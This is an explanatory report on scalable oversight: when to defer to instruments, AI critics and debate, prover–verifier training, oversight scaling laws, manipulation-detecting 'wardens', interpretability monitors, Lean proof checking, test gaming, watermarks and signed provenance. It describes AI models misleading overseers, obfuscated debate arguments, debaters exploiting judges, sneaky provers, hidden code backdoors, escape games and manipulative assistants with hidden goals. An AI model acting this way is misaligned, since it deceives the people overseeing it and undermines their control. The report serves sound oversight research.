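### The case for deferring entirely

Basu and colleagues advise trial judges to rely only on a validated system. The same advice applies to any instrument that is more accurate than the person using it. If that person can't tell which of its answers are wrong, most of the answers they change will have been right. By this reasoning, all 57 listeners, nine of the ten people in Brno and most people looking for fake hotel reviews should have accepted the instrument's answer.

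This argument is strong when the instrument has passed a test in the conditions of the case. It is much weaker elsewhere, because the test is the only reason to think the instrument is more accurate. A person may notice that a clip is two seconds long, or that a recording comes from an unfamiliar kind of phone, when the instrument would still return a number with high confidence. Overseers should check whether the test covers the case before they see the instrument's answer, because afterwards anyone who dislikes the answer can find something unusual about the case.

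Another objection is that a person has to answer for the decision. A defendant or a patient is entitled to an explanation from a person, and an organisation needs somebody with the authority to stop a system that goes wrong. But that person doesn't have to reconsider every verdict. A manager can take responsibility for choosing the instrument, checking how it was tested and withdrawing it when conditions change. A reviewer who must sign hundreds of verdicts a day with no means of assessing them takes the blame for mistakes they cannot prevent.

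Deferring to an adviser makes no sense when the adviser is the model under review. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 75%, more than the average participant, but would have caught none of the model's errors. A good record is also less reassuring here, because a model that behaves well on routine questions could still mislead its overseers on the few that matter most. An overseer who intends to defer therefore needs an instrument that doesn't depend on the model's own account of its work.

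### When an override helps

Suppose an instrument gives one of two verdicts and is right a share a of the time. A reviewer overrides a share h of its wrong verdicts and a share f of its right ones. The overrides correct (1 − a) × h of all cases and spoil a × f, so they improve accuracy only if

h / f > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's objection, and the right side is the odds that the instrument was right, so the objection has to be stronger when the instrument is more accurate.

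| Instrument's accuracy | Likelihood ratio an objection must exceed | Share of errors a reviewer must catch if 5% of right verdicts are overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 15% |
| 87% | 6.7 | 33% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible |

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants fell short even though their objections contained information. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, so h was 37.5%. Their overall score of 71% implies that they failed to accept about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, so f was about 18%. Their objections therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, but they needed a ratio above 3. Even 2.1 overstates how well they did, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

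A reviewer is most likely to reach the required ratio by knowing something that the instrument didn't measure. If a bank's voice system reports a ratio of 20 in favour of a caller being the customer, but the clerk can see the real customer at the counter, the clerk should override the system. But a clerk who only feels that the voice sounds slightly wrong may be noticing an oddity that the system has already accounted for, and counting it again would give it too much weight.

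People and instruments sometimes have different information. *Speaker verification by inexperienced and experienced listeners vs. speaker verification system* (Kahn, Audibert and colleagues, 2011) found that listeners' decisions partly complemented those of an automatic system. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models did better than either alone, because the people and the models made different kinds of mistakes. These groups combined separate diagnoses, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants revised their own answers after seeing the model's.

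This suggests collecting the reviewer's answer before showing them the instrument's, then combining the two with a formula fitted to known cases. Collecting the reviewer's answer first preserves their independent judgment, but it won't prevent bias on its own. Recchia and colleagues' participants all gave an initial answer and still moved towards the model's. The formula also needs to give each source the right weight. Matějka and colleagues averaged the ten people's scores with the system's, and the result was no more accurate than the system alone.

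Overseers also need a record of how each reviewer's past overrides turned out, because a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute. The record has to be fairly long, because a reviewer whose overrides are right only half the time, and so gain nothing, would still get four out of four right one time in 16. The Brno researcher's four successes therefore justify testing him further, but not yet letting him overrule the system.

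The analysis so far treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that 99% of the outputs an instrument passes are safe, and that releasing a dangerous output does 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one. A reviewer's objection then justifies holding back a passed output if its likelihood ratio is above 99/100, so even a weak objection with a ratio of 2.1 is enough. If half of the outputs the instrument flags are dangerous, the reviewer's grounds for releasing one would need a ratio above 100. An organisation could therefore let any reviewer block an output, but require separate evidence before a reviewer releases a flagged one.

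## Can critiques and debates between AIs make errors visible?

A reviewer who can't find a flaw may still recognise it once somebody points it out. A programmer might reread a long function without noticing that it mishandles an empty list, then confirm the problem within seconds when a colleague mentions it. Several designs for overseeing AI therefore use AI models to look for errors and leave the judge to check what they find.

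### Four designs

The simplest design is a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer, quotes the parts that seem wrong and explains why. The judge then checks each comment. Instead of asking "Is this program correct?", the judge can ask "Does line 40 fail on an empty list?" This works only if the critic finds the real flaws and the judge can tell a true comment from a false one.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AIs in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models see a question and give different answers, then take turns arguing until a judge decides who has won. One model's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge's verdicts are the reward in training, and a trained model can later answer questions without a debate.

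In theory, debate can help a judge assess an argument that is too long to check in full. Suppose one model presents a proof of 1,024 steps, one of which is false. Its opponent identifies which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on, until after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check. The judge only needs to be able to tell whether that step is true, even if the whole proof is too hard to evaluate. This works only if the opponent can locate the mistake. More generally, debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

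Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for a person to check. To summarise a novel, a model can summarise each chapter and then summarise the summaries. A person can compare each summary with a few pages of text, so nobody has to judge the final summary against the whole book. This works only if every serious error is visible within some part or in the way the parts fit together, and a program can fail even though each function matches its description. Small error rates also add up. A reviewer who has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound part, independently, would reject at least one part of a sound 50-part project about 64% of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

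The last design, prover–verifier training, changes how a model writes. A large model, the prover, learns to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, can check. This is meant to help people tell sound solutions from flawed ones too, which requires that roughly the same things be hard to check for the verifier and for a human reader.

### What a critic adds

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors at OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of each altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

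CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the programs themselves. These contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors also preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for bugs ChatGPT made by itself.

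However, the contractors who compared the critiques had already read a description of the bug. Their preferences are good evidence that the critic finds real bugs, but they don't show whether a judge without that description could tell true comments from false ones.

In another test, closer to a judge's real situation, the researchers ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly poor rating. Part of this difference is probably because the critic had picked out worse answers. The test also had no answer key, so it can't show how often the critic was right rather than merely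 convincing.

Critics invent flaws, and CriticGPT did so more often than people. McAleese and colleagues found that critics that made more comments were more likely to catch the real bug but also more likely to report imaginary ones. They controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing among them with an adjustable bonus for extra comments. They did not know which setting would produce the best training labels.

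People can also filter the comments. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented or trivial ones, though people working alone included fewer still. So the contractors could tell true comments from false ones at least some of the time. This may have been easy here because a person had already spotted the natural bugs in this test. The programs were also short, and McAleese and colleagues warn that a bug spread over many lines may be hard to point to.

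### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each debater argued for one of two answers over three rounds, and a tool marked any quotation that appeared in the text. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

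| Help available | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human judges' result is impressive, because people who could read the stories scored about 89% on questions of this kind in earlier research. But the study used only 21 judges, who were trained and then selected for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with others.

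Khan and colleagues also tested whether judges reward style over truth. They had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made model judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. An opponent can quote the passage that a misleading argument leaves out, while a judge questioning a lone consultant may not know the passage exists. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotations.

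The judges' disadvantage in this setup was also unusually easy to fix. They lacked only a text, and verified quotations gave them pieces of it. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotation tool, a debater could have invented a different story. Even with hidden texts, debate has not always worked. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people argued for one or two turns and judges' accuracy did not significantly improve.

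### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, with language models as the judges. Across all nine sets, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate also made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering without help. Giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it, so an overseer who can provide the missing document should do that first.

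On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, debate helped much less. GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself.

Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. When researchers assign the consultant's side, a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. The same judge would have scored 84% when the consultant chose its own side on these text questions, because it chose correctly that often.

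Debate was most useful when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer. Judges agreed with a lone consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. When they also saw an opponent's arguments, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also a few more of the right ones. Because right choices were much more common, overall accuracy on these questions stayed about the same for the strongest judge and fell for the weaker ones. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar pattern in people, who did better on questions the model had got wrong if they had first read arguments for both answers.

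*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as judges with nothing hidden. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. One debate was about whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

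Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a consultant left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but the group started below 50%, so participants would have achieved about half of the improvement by abandoning their beliefs and guessing at random. After the debate, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, which is not clearly better than guessing. It is also not clearly better than the consultancy group's final score, since that group had only about 80 people.

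About 127 other participants in the trial provide stronger evidence. They read a debate and then discussed it in small groups, and 63% chose the right answer before the discussion. Across these participants and the first group, the figure is about 61%, which is unlikely to be luck. Discussion did not improve accuracy, but judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right more often, 74% of the time. Debate therefore seems to help people a little even when nothing is hidden, though far less than it helped Khan and colleagues' judges.

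Carro and colleagues had mixed results with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. A developer who used such a model to judge debates during training could get worse labels than by asking the model to judge without a debate.

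Researchers don't yet have a good way to simulate the gap between people and a much more capable AI system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that hiding a text from the judge leaves the judge's reasoning intact, while using a weaker model as the judge may leave it unable to follow the arguments. Experiments that hide a text could therefore make debate look more effective than it is, and experiments with a weaker judge could make it look less effective.

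### When a lie can win

A lie is easiest to refute when somebody can find the false step and the judge can check it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where a compelling lie may defeat the right answer. Many questions in AI oversight, such as whether an experiment is good evidence that a model is safe, are more like choosing a policy than solving equations.

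A dishonest debater can also make a mistake impossible to find. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that the opponent can only guess where the error is. In the 1,024-step proof, an opponent might know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong. It could not say which half contains the mistake, and a single guess at the step would have about a one in a thousand chance of being right. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical remedy by Brown-Cohen and others, in which the opponent estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of finding the false one.

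People may have little resistance to a well-argued falsehood. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to change people's minds in conversation. Arguments for true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure. False claims did worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. These conversations had no opposing debater, so they don't refute the claim behind debate, but they suggest that a judge's protection against false arguments has to come mainly from the opponent.

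Training debaters adds a risk, because they can learn a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and other researchers in which training with a weaker judge made a model more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A more encouraging 2026 study by Zachary Kenton and other researchers found that models trained by debate exploited flaws in their reward less than models trained on an AI judge's ordinary labels did.

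An opponent also helps little if it shares the other debater's mistake. Most of these experiments used two copies of one model. If both copies wrongly believe that a drug is safe, the one assigned to argue that it's dangerous doesn't know what the real danger is. Carro and colleagues cite work by Elasky and others in which debate without a hidden text helped only when the debaters could classify the answers better than the judge.

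By Mahran's criterion, a critic adds something only if it can tell apart outputs that the judge and the existing monitors cannot. Panels of judges have the same limit, and Carro and colleagues' panels show how much mixing different models can matter. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their minds 16.5% of the time when they were right and 8.6% of the time when they were wrong. In mixed groups, they changed their minds 11.1% of the time when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong, so discussion tended to correct errors instead of spreading them.

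### Solutions written for a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became more accurate but eventually almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on.

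The researchers then trained the prover and verifier together. In each round, a new verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover was then rewarded for writing solutions that convinced the verifier, which had to be correct in its "helpful" role and incorrect in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier also trained on these solutions, so it had to learn to catch the sneaky prover's latest errors.

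The method aims for two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that no sneaky prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. Neural networks achieve both only approximately, and the researchers could test soundness only against the attacks they tried.

Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. The final solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training and were correct more often, though not as often as those from the model trained only on right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Contractors also found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds, although the researchers say this part of the study may have been flawed.

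Training worked with a verifier about a thousandth of the prover's size (measured by computing power) but became unstable with one ten times smaller still. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

Solutions written for a small model to check also became easier for people to check, which is encouraging. But these were school problems, which the contractors found hard to check mainly because they had so little time. Training also required the correct answer to every problem. If a question has no answer key and a formal proof checker can't verify the solution, an overseer would have to hope that the model still writes checkable solutions.

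### A wider gap between overseer and system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system gets stronger. They had language models play four games, each with one side acting as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it. From the results, they gave every model an Elo rating for each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H,

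chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point deficit gives 1/11, or about 9%. The researchers then measured how these ratings rose with general ability, using scores from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes for the better of two answers.

They also allowed for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rates for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

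| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model deliberately hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge has almost no advantage over guessing. Debate seems to do much better than the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would also win half the debates. One result favours debate. More capable models made better judges on most sets of questions, while more capable debaters were not much better at winning. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from being stronger than overseers did, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

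The percentages are rough because they come from extending fitted lines, and the models were following instructions to misbehave in simple games. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure how much people like a model's style. But the estimates are a good reason not to assume that oversight that works with today's models will keep working.

### A warden for conversations

Some of the best recent results with human participants come from a design that leaves the decision entirely to the user. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people talked to an AI assistant and then made decisions such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected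 manipulation. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the assistant, Gemini 3 Flash.

The manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The effect was clear in three of the four scenarios. The exception was hiring, where the warden was worse at warning people about manipulation and sometimes mistook a fair discussion of the candidates for an attempt to steer the user.

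Because of these false alarms, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when the assistant was honest. If a bad decision does the same harm in either case, the warden does more good than harm only if more than about 20% of conversations involve manipulation (8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6)). If giving in to manipulation does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 2.4%. A warden therefore makes more sense for large payments or access to private files than for everyday questions. The 8.6 points may overstate the harm, because people who refused an honest assistant access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed.

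Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which a language model played the user. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator. A weak warden may do well because it only has to detect that the assistant is pushing one fund and hiding its fees, not work out which fund is best.

However, nobody had trained the manipulative assistants to get past a warden. In the simulations, telling the model playing the user to be sceptical worked almost as well as some wardens. The experiment with people had no group that received only a general warning, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the warden's specific advice.

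### Reading a model's internal activity

Critics, debaters and wardens all work from what a model writes, and the model could learn to write text that looks innocent. Another approach is to examine the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. People can't read these directly, so researchers are building tools that translate them into text. Such a tool could help a judge tell whether a model believes its answer or is knowingly giving a false one, even if the answer would be identical in both cases.

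Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for deployed models on tools of this kind. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A judge can't check a translation against the original, because the original is millions of numbers. A fluent but wrong translation would look as convincing as a correct one. Researchers therefore need to validate the tool, for instance by training a model to keep a particular secret and measuring how often the translation reveals it. They could also measure how often the tool reports secrets in models that have none.

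Even a tool that passed could have blind spots, as judges do, so a translation that mentions no deception is weak evidence of honesty unless tests have shown that the tool would have revealed deception. Mahran argues that a model that controls one source of information, such as its written reasoning, can hide only what the sources it doesn't control also fail to reveal, provided that the overseer compares them. If a translation contradicted the model's written reasoning, the overseer would have good reason to investigate, even without yet knowing which was wrong.

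## When can mechanical checks and records of origin replace inspection?

With critiques, debates and translations of a model's activity, a judge still has to decide what to believe. Some questions can be settled without a judge's impression. For example, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and a bank can ring a customer back to find out who was calling. These checks work even if nobody can see or hear the difference that matters, but each settles a narrower question than the one the overseer started with.

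### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, then a person or an AI model supplies a proof. Most proofs use tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps. A tactic must produce a full proof in Lean's basic logic, which a small program called the kernel then checks. As Lean's documentation explains, a bug in a tactic therefore can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

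The kernel could have bugs too. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, which can recheck all of Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50% slower than the kernel. A faulty proof would have to get past both programs, although a mistake in the logic they share would affect both.

A proof can also pass Lean's check without exploiting a bug or establishing its result. The keyword "sorry" tells Lean to accept a gap for now, and an added axiom can assume the result. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, which exposes both problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks, because their code could interfere with the checking. It recommends Comparator for high-stakes cases. The overseer writes the statement in a separate file, and Comparator builds the proof in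 isolation, rechecks it and confirms that it proves that exact statement. The overseer must still write the right statement and trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator and the isolation.

### Does the formal statement mean what people intended?

The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (Freeman, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's forum, members examined a published Lean version of the problem. Tomas Skrivan noticed that it defined a flow that stays smooth forever as one whose end time equals infinity, but also required the end time to be an ordinary number. Mirek Olšák proved in a few lines of Lean that, under these definitions, no flow stays smooth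 forever.

The file also let people choose the region of space that the fluid occupied, even an empty one. Every equation holds in an empty region because there is no fluid for which it could fail. Olšák used this to prove that no flow ever breaks down. The two results make no sense together, but both followed from the definitions, so a proof checker would accept them.

Skrivan and Olšák found the errors by looking for a proof that was far too easy, which is a good test of any formal statement. An overseer can also ask two people to write the statement independently, then have Lean check that the two versions are equivalent. Some authors warn readers about their own statements. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a collection of formal statements, labels two of them incomplete and "not a valid target".

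### A proof that nobody had to read first

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and another model then took 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. The agents used about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the problem. At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 700 years to read that much.

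The published paper is 166 pages long. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) recalls an old rule of thumb that translating one page of a textbook into formal mathematics takes about 40 hours. At that rate, translating the paper would have taken one person more than three years of full-time work.

Experts would normally spend months checking a proof of this length before relying on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported within a day that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. People still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the original problem, but reading a statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading 166 pages of argument.

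Researchers have changed how they publish as a result. Lance Fortnow writes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up so others can follow it. Tristan Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check hadn't finished. According to Quanta Magazine, he did release another paper, which he called "AI slop" and apologised for.

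### Correct theorem, unchecked paper

A Lean proof doesn't show that the paper published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, illustrate this with the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the original argument was wrong.

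The Lean code and the text of the Navier–Stokes paper differ in places. One lemma in the text bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof uses a different argument to prove a different bound on the effect of pressure.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatches are harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down, but they matter to a mathematician who builds on the paper's four-derivative lemma, because the Lean check doesn't cover that lemma as written.

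The researchers also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but an overseer usually needs to check only one text. In the researchers' examples, GPT-6 Astra took just over three minutes to explain each mismatch, though they had told it which passage to examine. An AI model could therefore help people compare a paper with its formal version, even if nobody can guarantee that it will find every difference.

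### Why passing tests proves less

Lean began as a tool for proving that software is correct, but developers check most software with tests. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected answer. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of inputs. At a billion tests a second, checking them all would take nearly 600 years, so developers test a few pairs and hope the rest behave similarly.

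A program can pass a few tests without solving the task, for example by storing the expected answers. More often, it handles the ordinary cases and fails on one that nobody wrote a test for. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Jiawei Liu and other researchers gave a popular set of programming problems about 80 times as many tests. The share of AI-written solutions that passed fell by as much as 28.9%. The models are old, but the missing tests were a fault in the benchmark that a better model wouldn't have fixed.

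A failed test is strong evidence of a bug if the test is correct. The value of a pass depends on what share of wrong programs also pass. Suppose all correct programs and 20% of wrong ones pass a set of tests. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.2, or 5, in favour of the program being correct. If a developer trains a model to pass those tests and 80% of its wrong programs now pass, the ratio falls to 1.25. This is roughly what went wrong when Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing two easy tests. Keeping some tests secret from the model slows the decline, but even secret tests cover only the cases their writers thought of.

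A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input, but the specification can have gaps. If it requires a sorting program only to return a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Writing such conditions is manageable for sorting but much harder for a task like "handle customers' complaints fairly".

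### Papers that their authors can't explain

A correct proof may be worth little to other researchers if nobody can explain why it works or why it matters. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, is trying to address this for its 2027 meeting. In *Explaining the New Policies*, its organisers write that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them. These people may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers.

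The conference now allows each person at most five submissions, publishes every submission under its authors' names and requires a video explaining the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI but requires them to disclose substantial use. Reviewers may also use AI without breaching confidentiality, because the submissions are public.

In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute talk by a human author who is visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. A paper with a good theorem could therefore be rejected because its author is a bad speaker. The video is also a weak test of understanding, since an author could rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can ask questions. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but would take more of the reviewers'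 time.

The committee's time is already scarce. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if only one member watched each video. Submissions doubled despite the limit of five papers, though there might have been even more without it. The organisers call the rules experiments, and they won't send authors their decisions until February 2027.

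### Watermarks in audio and text

Mechanical checks can also help identify where content came from. A classifier estimates from the content whether an AI made it. A watermark is a signal that the generator adds deliberately, and in audio it is usually a faint pattern that people can't hear but a matching detector can find.

Text has no background noise in which to hide a pattern, so the generator hides it in its choice of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and other researchers published in 2023, each word determines how a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves for the next word. (Real systems use tokens instead of words.) When several words would fit, the generator favours green ones. A detector that has the secret rule can then count the green words.

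Ordinary text should be about half green, so a person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A watermarked passage with 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above that, and chance alone would produce that many in roughly one in 100 million passages. A 20-word message with 14 green words has the same proportion, but chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in 17. The method also works badly when the writer has little choice of words, as in a quotation or a list of capital cities.

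Paraphrasing replaces green words with whatever words the new writer chooses. If only 110 of the 200 words remained green, the count would be almost no evidence of a watermark. A longer text can make up for this. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and others found that a detector needed about 800 tokens on average to identify watermarked text that people had heavily paraphrased, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

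Audio watermarks have similar weaknesses. In *How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (2025), Yizhu Wen and other researchers tested nine of them against 22 kinds of attack and distortion, and none survived all 22. An attacker needs only one method that works, and can keep trying if the detector is public.

Finding a watermark in a recording is good evidence that a particular generator processed it, but doesn't show that the whole recording is fake. Someone might have used an AI tool to remove noise from a real interview, or added a watermark to a genuine recording to discredit it.

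The absence of a watermark means much less, because many generators don't add one. Suppose a detector finds 95% of watermarks and falsely reports a watermark in 0.1% of genuine recordings. The table shows how reliable its findings would be in two situations.

| Situation | Share of AI recordings with a watermark | Ratio for "AI" if the detector finds one | Ratio for "real" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
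| Ordinary social media posts | 60% | 570 | 2.3 |
| Scam calls | 5% | 48 | 1.05 |

(The figures are illustrative.)

Fraudsters can choose a generator that adds no watermark, so a bank can learn almost nothing about a suspicious call from the lack of one. If the bank took the missing watermark as proof that the caller was human, it would be worse off than if it had never run the detector.

### Signed histories of files

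A camera or editing program can attach a record of origin to a file, as an alternative to marking fakes. C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, specifies how. The program computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. It combines the hash with a description, such as the camera used or the edits made, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is valid and that the file has not changed since.

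Forging the signature without the key is practically impossible, but a misleading image can still carry a valid signature. In 2025 a photographer discovered that Nikon's Z6III camera could sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for the feature. Even a camera that works perfectly can sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. A valid record therefore proves that a particular key signed this exact file, but whether to believe the record's description of the file depends on who held the key.

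A missing record of origin proves almost nothing about a file, since most files never had one and a screenshot or an upload can remove it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight social media platforms. Although the signature system worked, only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

Records of origin are more useful when one organisation controls every step from creation to use. If a newsroom requires its own photographers to use signing cameras, a photograph without a record should have an explanation, and an editor can ask for it. Similarly, a company that signs every message its AI agents send to one another can investigate any message that arrives unsigned.

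### Ringing back

Listeners in Barrington and colleagues' study usually took a voice clone for the person it copied. The person taking a call can avoid having to judge the voice by hanging up and ringing a number they already have for the customer. The real customer will either confirm the request or know nothing about it, however good the clone was.

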